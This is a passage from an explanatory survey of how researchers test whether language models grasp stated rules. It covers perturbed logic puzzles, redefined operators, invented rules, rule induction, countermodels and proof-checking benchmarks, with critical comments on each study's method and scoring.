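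The researchers infer that o3 and o4-mini make the same change of strategy, because the models' token use follows the same pattern. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the models' traces are hidden. The researchers measured the change only against string length, although accuracy also fell as grammars grew.

Accumulated slips and abandoned methods need different remedies. Voting on single steps can correct occasional slips, but if the model no longer works through the rules, voting can't help unless someone first breaks the task into steps. Reading the traces, or at least comparing their length with the number of steps the task requires, helps show which problem a model has.

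### Newer models

Later models can solve larger puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several on nine tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro got through five or six levels on most tasks before its accuracy fell, and Gemini 3 Pro came close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, typically failed between the first and third levels on the more demanding tasks. On block-stacking problems, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro did well even when the wording disguised the familiar puzzle, so it is less likely that the model was recalling published solutions.

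Newer models can still fail on very deep problems when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on logic circuits with depths of 15, 127 and 255. Without tools, both models' accuracy collapsed at the greater depths, although every request finished. Their accuracy per step held up much better when they could write and run code. With code, the model has to state the procedure correctly, and a computer carries it out. A good score is therefore evidence that the model knows the rule, but not that it can execute the rule unaided.

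## Changing the rules the model is given

A model can fail on a large puzzle even though it has learned the rule, so changing the rule while keeping the size fixed tests comprehension more directly. The tester makes a small change to a problem (a perturbation), has a solver recompute the answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. A model that recalls a similar problem, or repeats a pattern from its training data, tends to give the old answer.

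### Five kinds of change

In the three-person puzzle about knights and knaves, C said "A is a knight", and the solution was A a knave, B a knight and C a knave. Suppose C says "A is a knave" instead. C is then a knight exactly when A is a knave, so A and C are of different types. B said they were the same type, so B is a knave. A called B a knave, which is now true, so A is a knight. C called A a knave, which is false, so C is a knave. Changing one word reverses the answers for A and B but not for C.

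Testers make other changes too, and an error means something different in each case.

| Change | Example | Correct answer | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | New names, or the statements in another order | Stays the same | The model relies on the phrasing |
| One premise | C says "A is a knave" | Changes | The model recalls a similar problem, or solves such puzzles unreliably |
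| A rule removed or contradicted | C's statement is missing | May no longer follow | The model completes a familiar pattern |
| A familiar word or symbol redefined | Knights lie and knaves tell the truth | Usually changes | Habit overrides the stated rule |
| A new word or symbol | "Daxes" tell the truth and "wugs" lie | Stays the same apart from the names | The model can't apply the stated definition, even with no habit in the way |

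### The Knights and Knaves study

In 2024, Xie and colleagues used these puzzles to measure how much of a model's success comes from memorizing its training problems. They compared a model to a student who can answer the practice questions but fails when the exam changes them slightly. Their memorization score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles

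where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and 360 of those 900 after a change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 0.4, so its score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so it has to be read alongside the accuracy.

An unreliable model can also get a positive score without memorizing anything. If it solves 70% of all puzzles, and its success on a changed puzzle is independent of its success on the original, its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The researchers therefore also measured the score on new puzzles, where it was generally lower than on the training puzzles.

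The researchers changed the puzzles in six ways. Two changes altered the logic by replacing either one person's whole statement or a single claim within it, and a program kept only the changed puzzles that had exactly one solution, different from the original. The other four altered the language by using unusual names, renaming the roles (to saints and sinners, for example), reordering the statements, or reversing the roles so that knights were the liars.

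Of 17 models tested at the time without special training, the best apart from OpenAI's o1 solved at most 70% of the two-person puzzles and 11% of the eight-person ones. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using a separate copy for each number of people in a puzzle. They trained some copies on the answers alone and others on worked solutions as well.

GPT-4o-mini learned its smaller training puzzles almost perfectly. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 50%, meaning that a model solved the original but not the changed version of about half the puzzles. Changing the logic hurt performance more than changing the names or the order.

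Reversing the roles reduced accuracy the most, to close to zero. The program swaps the words "knight" and "knave" throughout the puzzle, so in the three-person example A now says "B is a knight", C says "A is a knave", and knights lie. The solution is that A is a knight, B a knave and C a knight. A model that repeated the original solution would get all three people wrong. A model that used the new statements but still treated knights as truthful would answer that A is a knave, B a knave and C a knight. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these errors. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models treated knights as truthful because knights usually are in stories. They call this change "somewhat adversarial" and base their conclusions mainly on the other changes.

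The same fine-tuning also improved accuracy on puzzles that the models could not have memorized. Training on puzzles of one size, measured by the number of people, generally raised accuracy on all other sizes, both larger and smaller. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before training and about 0.4% expected from guessing. It also solved about 90% of new puzzles with four or five people.

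During training, the memorization score rose even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 95% while the share falls from 90% to 55%, the score rises from 0.36 to 0.52.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on answers that were each wrong about at least one person. It still improved on new puzzles, perhaps because most of the answers were partly right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

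The models had evidently memorized old puzzles and also learned a method that worked on many new ones. It is less clear whether that method was the full rule, and Xie and colleagues ask whether the models had learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles.

### Removing a rule or contradicting it

A model that checks each step of a proof should notice when a step is missing. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2026) tested this with chains of rules such as "green things are cold, cold things are rough, rough things are young, young things are nice". They fine-tuned three small models on 80 such problems, each with four true-or-false questions, then tested them on altered versions of the problems.

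Some changes to the rules preserved their meaning. For instance, "if cold, then rough" is equivalent to "if not rough, then not cold" and to "not cold, or rough". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Change | BERT-base | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Redundant rule removed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules rewritten with one equivalence | 99.3 to 100 | 95.3 to 100 | 100 |
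| Rules rewritten with two to five equivalences | 100 | 64.5 | 99.3 |
| Necessary rule removed | 29.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Contradictory fact added | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a necessary rule was removed, the models scored 25% to 30%. Bao and Fu describe this as near chance, but chance on a true-or-false question is 50%, so the scores point to a systematic error, as they did for RuleTaker's shallow models. Bao and Fu think the models completed the chain as if the missing rule were still there.

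A model that always answered "true" could produce almost the same table. If "true" was the right answer to every original question, such a model would score 100% on the originals and on any rewriting that preserved the meaning. It would score 25% if removing a rule left "true" as the right answer to one question in four, and 0% if a contradiction made "false" the right answer to all of them. The perfect scores on rewritten rules would then not be evidence of comprehension. Qwen2's 64.5% on the heavily rewritten rules shows that it did not always answer "true", but the other two models come close to this pattern. RuleTaker's model, trained on balanced answers, usually did change its answer when a needed sentence was removed.

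The zeros after a contradiction may also be due to the lack of a specified convention for handling contradictions. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, while other systems withhold judgement or give one source priority. The models had trained only on consistent problems, and their input contained only facts, rules and a question, so neither their training nor their input specified which convention applied. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they understood the rules.

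### Rules with exceptions

Laws and insurance policies often contain rules that cancel other rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests models on 225 cases involving such rules, divided into four sets. Two sets come from British citizenship requirements, one from an invented spacecraft law, and one from an invented insurance policy modelled on real clauses. The study comes from Aethis, which makes the rule engine that the study compares with the models.

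Under the spacecraft law, a pilot needs a licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. A pilot therefore meets this requirement if

(licence and 500 hours) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through the last part alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time.

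In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, Sonnet 4.6 got 62, and GPT-5.4 got all 68. In every error, the model rejected someone who qualified. The researchers gave Opus the seven cases it had failed ten more times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong, so the errors were not random. A prompt that stressed the exemptions reduced Opus's wrong rejections from seven to four, but it also caused 20 wrong acceptances, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

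Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April, using the same prompt and model names. Opus 4.6 got 67 cases right and Sonnet 4.6 got 60. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of 58 insurance cases in March, missed none. The changes for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 are small enough to be chance, but Opus's improvement is hard to explain by chance because it had previously failed 70 times in a row. The researchers attribute that improvement to an unannounced update. A newer model, Opus 4.7, solved every spacecraft and insurance case in the main sets.

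They then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 solved all of them at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 and Opus 4.7 solved 18. Three of the four configurations wrongly approved the same claim, which fell into a gap in the policy. The claim was for property that workers had damaged to reach a defect. The project was large enough to qualify for extra cover, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition, so the extra cover never applied.

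The company's engine scored 100% throughout, but that is not a fair comparison because the answer key comes from the same formal rules that the engine runs. The score shows only that the engine executes those rules consistently. Also, no insurance professional independently checked the insurance cases.

Two corrections in the paper show that tests like this are easy to get wrong. An earlier version reported that GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort solved only 7 of 11 exception cases, but it solved all 11 in a rerun, and the researchers withdrew the finding. They also raised GPT-5.3's score on those cases from 3 to 7 because the original test cut off some responses before the answer appeared.

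### Redefining symbols in a program

Simpson and colleagues' rules are intricate, but their words have ordinary meanings. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed what the symbols mean. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a program in a small version of C and a complete set of formal rules for running it. For example, one rule defines the result of adding two numbers, and another defines how to store a value in a variable.

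The benchmark has three versions of the rules. In the standard version, every symbol has its usual meaning. In the swapped version, pairs of symbols swap meanings, so + subtracts, − adds, and 7 + 2 equals 5. Multiplication also swaps with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The new-symbol version replaces the familiar operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in ordinary text. These letters are defined only in the supplied rules.

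The models have three tasks: predicting the final value of every variable, naming the rules needed to run a short piece of code that leaves the variables unchanged until its last step, and writing out the full run with every rule and intermediate state. Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation by having them match rules to plain descriptions, with five options per question. Most models were nearly perfect, and the weakest scored about 80% to 90%.

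Seven of the 11 models were reasoning models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, were not. The table shows how often six of the 11 models got every final value right on the simplest set, 162 programs adapted by people. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, a fine-grained one that divides a calculation into tiny steps and a coarser one. They prompted Llama to write out its steps.

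| Model | Fine: standard | Fine: swapped | Fine: new symbols | Coarse: standard | Coarse: swapped | Coarse: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77 | 2 | 48 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

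The paper's abstract gives accuracy of up to 90% under standard rules, with drops of 40 to 60 points under changed rules and more complex programs. The detailed results vary more. Several models scored 98% or more under the standard rules, and some lost around 90 points when the operators were swapped, but Gemini lost only one to three points.

With swapped operators, QwQ got 71% of the programs right when the rules were in the coarse notation and 7% when they were in the fine one. A tester's conclusion about whether QwQ can follow a redefinition would therefore depend heavily on which notation they used.

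The models were less accurate on longer programs. On the most complex set, which was randomly generated, Gemini's accuracy in the fine notation was 69% with standard rules, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 55%, 17% and 23%, respectively.

In the fine notation, swapping the operators lowered QwQ's accuracy at naming the rules only from 49% to 44%, but lowered its accuracy on final values from 98% to 7%. Perhaps a model can identify the rule that belongs to a symbol without applying that rule, though the experiment doesn't test this.

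Writing out the full run was the hardest task. A run counted as correct only if every rule and every intermediate state was correct. Only four models got any runs completely right, even on the simplest programs. Gemini had the best score, 35%, with both swapped operators and new symbols. It scored 32% under the standard rules, so the changes to the rules can't explain its low score.

### Is a swap a test of comprehension or of habit?

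People too would make mistakes if they had to subtract at every plus sign, even if they understood the instruction. A low score with swapped operators may therefore measure how hard it is to suppress a habit. Occasional lapses also compound over a long program, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

The new symbols help separate the two explanations because a model has little or no habit to suppress when it reads them. In the fine notation, o3-mini lost 37 points with swapped operators but only 5 with new symbols, and QwQ lost 91 points with swapped operators and 12 with new symbols. Most of the loss for these two models came from the conflict with the operators' usual meanings, and they could apply unfamiliar definitions fairly well on simple programs. Llama still lost 29 points with new symbols, so habit doesn't explain all of its difficulty.

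The rare letters might themselves cause difficulties, because a model may split each one into several tokens and so have a longer text to process. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore replaced them with symbols that GPT-4o-mini reads as single tokens. Its accuracy in the fine notation did not improve, going from 8.4% to 7.0% without written steps and from 21.8% to 19.3% with them.

This is reasonable evidence that token splitting didn't cause GPT-4o-mini's failures, but the check covered only that model. The scores also differ from those in the main experiment, where GPT-4o-mini with written steps got 38% right with new symbols in the coarse notation. In the check, it got 18.1% with the same letters.

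Failures on swapped operators still count against rule comprehension, since the answer should depend on the stated rule even when the rule is strange. Gemini scored 97% and 98%, so the task is possible. But a model that fails only with swapped operators has a narrower problem than one that also fails with new symbols, and a single average would hide the difference.

### New rules for familiar games

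Models also learn habits from popular puzzles, since they were probably trained on thousands of ordinary Sudokus. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond changing symbols and alters the rules and form of the games. The benchmark has 5,250 puzzles from ten games, which the researchers compared with 1,389 ordinary ones.

Some puzzles are harder, with fewer or looser starting clues. Others have unusual rules or forms, such as a Sudoku with irregular regions, letters instead of digits, or diagonals that cannot repeat a digit. The rest have no solution.

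All the models did worse on the altered puzzles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the best open model and GPT-5 the best closed one. Kimi-K2-Instruct had the largest drop, and MiniMax-M1 had the lowest accuracy. The figures for closed models are less precise because the researchers tested them on only five puzzles from each subtask to save money.

Much of the decline came from greater difficulty rather than unfamiliar rules. Liang and colleagues estimated that enlarging the search space had the greatest overall effect of any kind of change. Most new rules also made the puzzles harder for a solver, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that a model ignored the rule.

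Minesweeper is the most useful case because the new rule made the puzzles easier for a solver. Normally, a number shows how many neighbouring cells contain mines. In the altered version, it shows how many clusters those mines form, so three neighbouring mines in one cluster count as 1, not 3. The researchers had to add clues to keep each solution unique, which reduced the number of choices a solver had to make, but the models' accuracy fell. Familiarity with the ordinary game may have contributed to the drop, but the new rule also requires tracking which mines are connected, and the number of choices may not reflect that extra work.

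On unsolvable puzzles, models often gave partial solutions that were plainly wrong. A correct answer of "unsolvable" can also be misleading. Liang and colleagues found that weaker models such as MiniMax-M1 sometimes gave this answer only because they had failed to find a solution. A tester can detect this by checking how often a model calls solvable puzzles unsolvable.

### A thousand invented rules

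Every test so far has adapted rules or games that models already know in some form. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a benchmark that instead uses 4.94 million invented rules. One rule is that entering a forest sets you on fire. The rules never contradict one another, and models can't work out the answers from common sense.

The model must find the rules it needs in a long list. Some questions need one rule. Others have several independent parts and need up to eight rules in all, and the hardest require a chain of up to four steps in which each conclusion triggers the next. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers when the prompt contained 1,000 rules, first in logical notation and then in English.

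| Model | One rule | Independent parts | Chains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.0 / 90.0 | 78.2 / 72.4 | 34.7 / 38.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.0 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 76.0 | 32.0 / 28.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 / 80.0 | 85.9 / 91.1 | 35.3 / 46.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 / 83.0 | 91.2 / 86.0 | 51.3 / 64.3 | 77.6 |

These models could usually apply a strange rule once, so unfamiliar content was not the main obstacle. Chains were much harder, even though they had at most four steps.

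To separate finding a rule from applying it, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B only the rules each question needed. The models then scored between 74% and 90%. Searching through irrelevant rules had clearly lowered their accuracy, but they still made mistakes when they didn't have to search.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up the relevant rules again at each step. With 1,000 rules it averaged 84.8%, up from 30.3% when it read them all in the prompt. With 10,000 rules it scored 57.0%, and 50.2% on rules from a collection it had not trained on. The small gap between the last two scores suggests that it learned to look up and apply rules in general and did not just memorize its training rules.

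### Designing the changes

Each problem needs at least two altered versions, one that changes the correct answer and one that leaves it the same. A model that always answers "true" can get one of these versions right but not both. The tester can report how often a model gets the original and both altered versions right.

The altered problems should be about as hard as the originals. The number of conflicts a solver encounters gives a rough check, as does the model's accuracy on new, unaltered problems of the same size. If a model solves 95% of its training puzzles but only 50% of new ones, it can be expected to score 50% on altered puzzles even if the change adds no difficulty.

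When a rule changes, a solver can compute the answer under both the old rule and the new one. The tester should use problems where the two answers differ and count how many of the model's errors match the old answer. If most do, the model is probably following the old rule. If the errors are scattered, calculation mistakes are more likely. When the change redefines a symbol, the tester can also run the same problems with new symbols as a second check.

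The prompt should say how to treat missing information and contradictions. For commercial models, the tester should also save the prompts, settings, dates and full answers, and rerun some of the original problems when repeating the test. The change in Opus 4.6 by April could be detected only because the March records existed.

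## Asking the model to find, state and prove

Changing a rule can show whether a model's answers depend on that rule, but a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. In PITA, correct labels often came with invalid proofs. Testers therefore also ask for the rule behind a set of examples, a proof that a conclusion follows, or a counterexample showing that it doesn't. A program can check most of these, so people don't have to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

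### Grading a stated rule by machine

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLR-Bench, a set of about 19,000 problems about trains. Each train has cars with properties such as colour and length, and a hidden rule determines whether it travels east or west. In an easy problem, the rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a long car. The model receives descriptions of several trains with their directions and has to write the rule in Prolog.

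The generator picks the rule first, then draws random trains and labels them until equal numbers are going in each direction. To grade an answer, a program runs the model's rule on the trains in the prompt and gives three scores. The syntax score is 1 if the rule is valid Prolog. The overall score is 1 if the rule classifies every train correctly. The partial score is the share of trains it classifies correctly, so a rule that classifies 14 of 16 correctly scores 0.875.

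The 20 levels range from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five. From level 6 onwards, a language model writes some of the rules, which can include arithmetic or recursion. Each level has 50 problems. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt and the total cost of all 1,000 problems.

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Valid Prolog (%) | Cost ($) |
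|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 | 80 | 207 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 98 | 96 | 40 | 21 | 88 | 24 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 91 | 81 | 25 | 9 | 91 | 7 |
| o1 | 92 | 89 | 41 | 15 | 68 | 365 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 94 | 47 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 576 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0.20 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Reasoning helped far more than size. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning mode, cost the most and failed almost completely beyond level 10.

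Helff and colleagues conclude that the models rarely have trouble writing valid Prolog and struggle mainly to find the right rule. This describes GPT-4o well, but not o3. Across all levels, o3 gave a valid rule 80% of the time and a correct one about 78% of the time, so around 97% of its valid rules were correct. Most of its failures were malformed or missing answers, which the researchers link to very long outputs.

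### When several rules fit

Suppose the prompt shows an eastbound train with one long red car and a westbound train with one short red car. The rule "has a long car" separates them, but so do "has a long red car" and "has no short car". SLR-Bench accepts any rule that classifies the trains in the prompt correctly. This is fair to the model, but it means a model can get a full score without finding the hidden rule. Even a list of the eastbound trains by name would pass under the scoring formula. Testing the model's rule on new trains would fail such a list, but it would also penalize "has a long red car", which was a reasonable guess.

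Another solution is to choose examples that only one rule of a stated kind can fit. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this with functions that rewrite strings of letters. Each function replaces or deletes letters based on a few neighbouring ones. For example, one function changes b to a whenever it comes right after "ba", so "bab" becomes "baa". The benchmark has three classes of function, which use earlier letters of the input, earlier letters of the output, or later letters of the output. All three are among the simplest classes in the theory of string functions.

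If an input-based function reads at most k letters at a time, including the one it changes, then its outputs for all strings of up to k letters determine it. With a two-letter alphabet and k = 3, there are only 15 such strings, counting the empty one. The prompt states the class, the alphabet and k, which excludes alternatives like quus that behave differently on longer inputs.

One function can have several descriptions. If a becomes b after b, adding the rule "a becomes b after bb" changes nothing. The researchers therefore compare the model's rules with the unique shortest set. Recall is the share of that set that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's rules that belong to the set. Compatibility is 1 if the model's rules reproduce every example and 0 otherwise. Equivalence is easy to misjudge by eye. The paper offers "a becomes b after ab or bb" as a wordier version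 of "a becomes b after b", but the two disagree on the string "ba".

With four letters, k = 4 and three rules to find, o3-mini's recall was between 63% and 73%, depending on the class. Its compatibility was 10% on two classes and 30% on the third, and the other five models scored 0% on all three. Each figure comes from ten functions, so 10% is a single success. Compatibility is also a strict measure, because a model with an independent 73% chance of finding each rule would find all three 39% of the time. For the input-based class, the prompt contained about 680 pairs of strings, so keeping track of a long list was part of the difficulty.

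### Hero's Journey

In June 2026, Zheng, Misra and colleagues introduced Hero's Journey, a text game in which a model has to find a rule and act on it. The player must defeat a guardian, who has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as berserker. A hidden rule determines which weapon works. The player reads accounts of earlier journeys, including four that follow no pattern, then travels to the armoury, buys a weapon and goes to fight. A player who chooses wrongly has to start again.

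The rules take four forms:

- Additive: class and role each add to the weapon's size.
- Compositional: class sets the size and role sets the colour.
- Conditional: class decides whether role sets the size or the colour.
- Override: class sets the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.

Four more tasks apply the same forms to the steps of the journey, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after buying the weapon.

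The accounts must contain enough information to identify the rule. If a ranger-prophet needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon a short purple one, nobody can tell whether "ranger" means large or red. The researchers therefore include guardians who share a class or a role. A table listing every combination seen so far would still fit the accounts, so they identify a single rule only among rules of the intended form.

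Zheng and colleagues measure two things. For rule verbalization, the model describes the rule in its own words, and another language model grades the description from 0 to 2, which the results rescale to 0 to 1. The grader agreed with two human raters about as closely as they agreed with each other. Efficient success is the share of games won, multiplied by

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options a player without the rule might have to try, and t is the attempt that succeeded. With five options, winning on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.375, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0. (The paper gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which is an arithmetic slip.)

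The researchers treat a score of 0 as brute force, but that is only the unluckiest case. A player who tries every option once in random order sometimes wins early, and averages

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1)

The table compares this average with the published scores. In each pair, efficient success comes first and rule verbalization second.

| Task | Random order | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Flash | People |
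|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, additive | 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Weapon, compositional | 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Weapon, conditional | 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Weapon, override | 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 |
| Steps, additive | 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
| Steps, compositional | 0.36 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
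| Steps, conditional | 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.57 |
| Steps, override | 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.71 |

Six models played all eight tasks, and across the 48 model-task pairs, the correlation between efficient success and verbalization was 0.54. For people it was 0.85, but only seven took part, and they played just one version of each task. The models also had only 512 tokens per response, which left little room for reasoning.

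When models succeed without stating the rule, some of that success looks like guessing. On the conditional weapon task, Gemini, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 4 could not state the rule and scored between 0.29 and 0.30, almost exactly what they would get by trying the six possible weapons in random order.

Another possibility is that models copy weapons from the accounts. To test this, the researchers varied how many accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B could read. On most tasks, efficient success rose until the accounts were sufficient to identify the rule, then levelled off, as expected if the models were finding the rule. On the conditional weapon task, efficient success peaked earlier and then fell. A player who picks at random among the weapons already mentioned has a good chance of being right when there are only a few accounts, but this chance shrinks as more weapons appear. The models' scores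 followed the same pattern, which suggests that the models were recalling examples.

GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem on the compositional steps task. It scored 0.42 for describing the rule, with credit for partly right descriptions, but only 0.03 for efficient success, far below the score for random order. GPT-5.4-mini also did better when asked to name the required steps than when it had to play the game, by 0.27 on the four steps tasks and 0.10 on the weapon tasks, even though the game gives credit for later attempts.

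### Showing that an argument fails

A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every situation where the premises are all true. To show that it doesn't follow, one needs only a countermodel, which is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, the argument "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; therefore Zindle is a rath" has a countermodel with two things, 0 and 1, where both are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and Zindle is 1.

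*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests three skills separately. In the translation task, the model turns a sentence into a formula, so "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx), or "for every x, if x is a rath then x is uffish". In the validity task, it is given premises and picks which of six conclusions follow. In the countermodel task, it is given an invalid argument in symbols and must describe a world of three things in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The solver Z3 checks whether a translation is equivalent to the intended formula and whether a countermodel works, so any correct answer counts.

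The test has 600 translation problems, 600 validity problems and 300 countermodel problems. Half of the translation and validity problems use nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, but this made little difference to the scores. The table gives percentages for the English versions, along with the countermodel results.

| Model | Validity | Translation | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 69 | 12 |
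| GPT-4o | 85 | 72 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 76 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 85 | 89 |
| o3 | 99 | 94 | 99 |

The first four models, which Rabern and colleagues class as conventional, judged validity well but mostly couldn't produce countermodels to show why an argument failed. With the nonsense versions included, GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity and 10.0% on countermodels, while Gemini scored 95.2% and 13.3%. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and o3, showed almost no gap.

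Part of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. A model can pick the right conclusion from six by elimination or a lucky guess, but to build a countermodel it must assign a meaning to every name and predicate while keeping every premise true. About 73% of the wrong countermodels were complete descriptions that didn't refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false. A model can therefore partly understand why an argument fails and still be unable to build a full countermodel.

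The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 100,000 translations and 100,000 countermodels. Its translation score rose from 8.3% to 95.7% and its countermodel score from 0% to about 23%, but its validity score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Most of the fall came from responses that never chose a conclusion. Among the rest, accuracy fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. The model had learned two skills that a logic student would use to judge validity, but it didn't use them to do so.

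### Writing and checking proofs

A model can write a proof to show that a conclusion follows from its premises. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, April 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks, and reports results for 24 models. Most tasks use a proof language small enough to explain in the prompt, so a model doesn't need to have studied a large system such as Lean. Each step of a proof names a rule, such as "from A and 'if A then B', conclude B", and a program checks the proof.

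The basic task has 400 problems, typically with three variables. Arkoudas and Batzoglou graded each proof with two checkers, one strict and one tolerant. The strict checker rejects any departure from the proof language. The tolerant checker repairs punctuation and allows small mistakes, such as taking the left half of "A and B" when the proof needs the right half. It still rejects any step whose conclusion doesn't follow.

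| Model | Strict (%) | Tolerant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 21 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 |

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a sound strategy in English, then grouped "A and B and C" as "(A and B) and C" in the formal proof. The prompt had specified "A and (B and C)", so the strict checker rejected the proof. The tolerant score is the better measure of whether a model can find a proof, while the strict score is relevant to whether it can follow the supplied rules exactly.

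A model may also succeed in one proof system and fail in another. A Hilbert system has a few axiom patterns and a single rule of inference, and a proof can't make temporary assumptions. On 200 Hilbert-system problems shorter than those in the basic task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71% with lenient checking. Only two of ten leading models proved "if A, then not not A", and the shorter of their proofs took nine steps. This doesn't show that the other eight fail to understand "not", because Hilbert proofs are notoriously awkward for people too.

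Having a model check someone else's proof also tests whether it can justify its judgement. In one task, 53 of 300 proofs contain an error, so always answering "correct" would score 82%. GPT-5.2 answered "incorrect" on 91% of the faulty proofs but found the faulty step in only 64% of them. DeepSeek-V3 called all 300 proofs incorrect, which would earn a perfect score if only the verdicts on faulty proofs counted, but it found the error in only 2% of the faulty ones.

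Arkoudas and Batzoglou also looked for models that contradict themselves. They took the proofs that nine strong models had written for 300 harder problems and asked each model, separately, whether each of its own steps followed. Models often rejected steps that they had written themselves. If x is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one such step, its stability index is

1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

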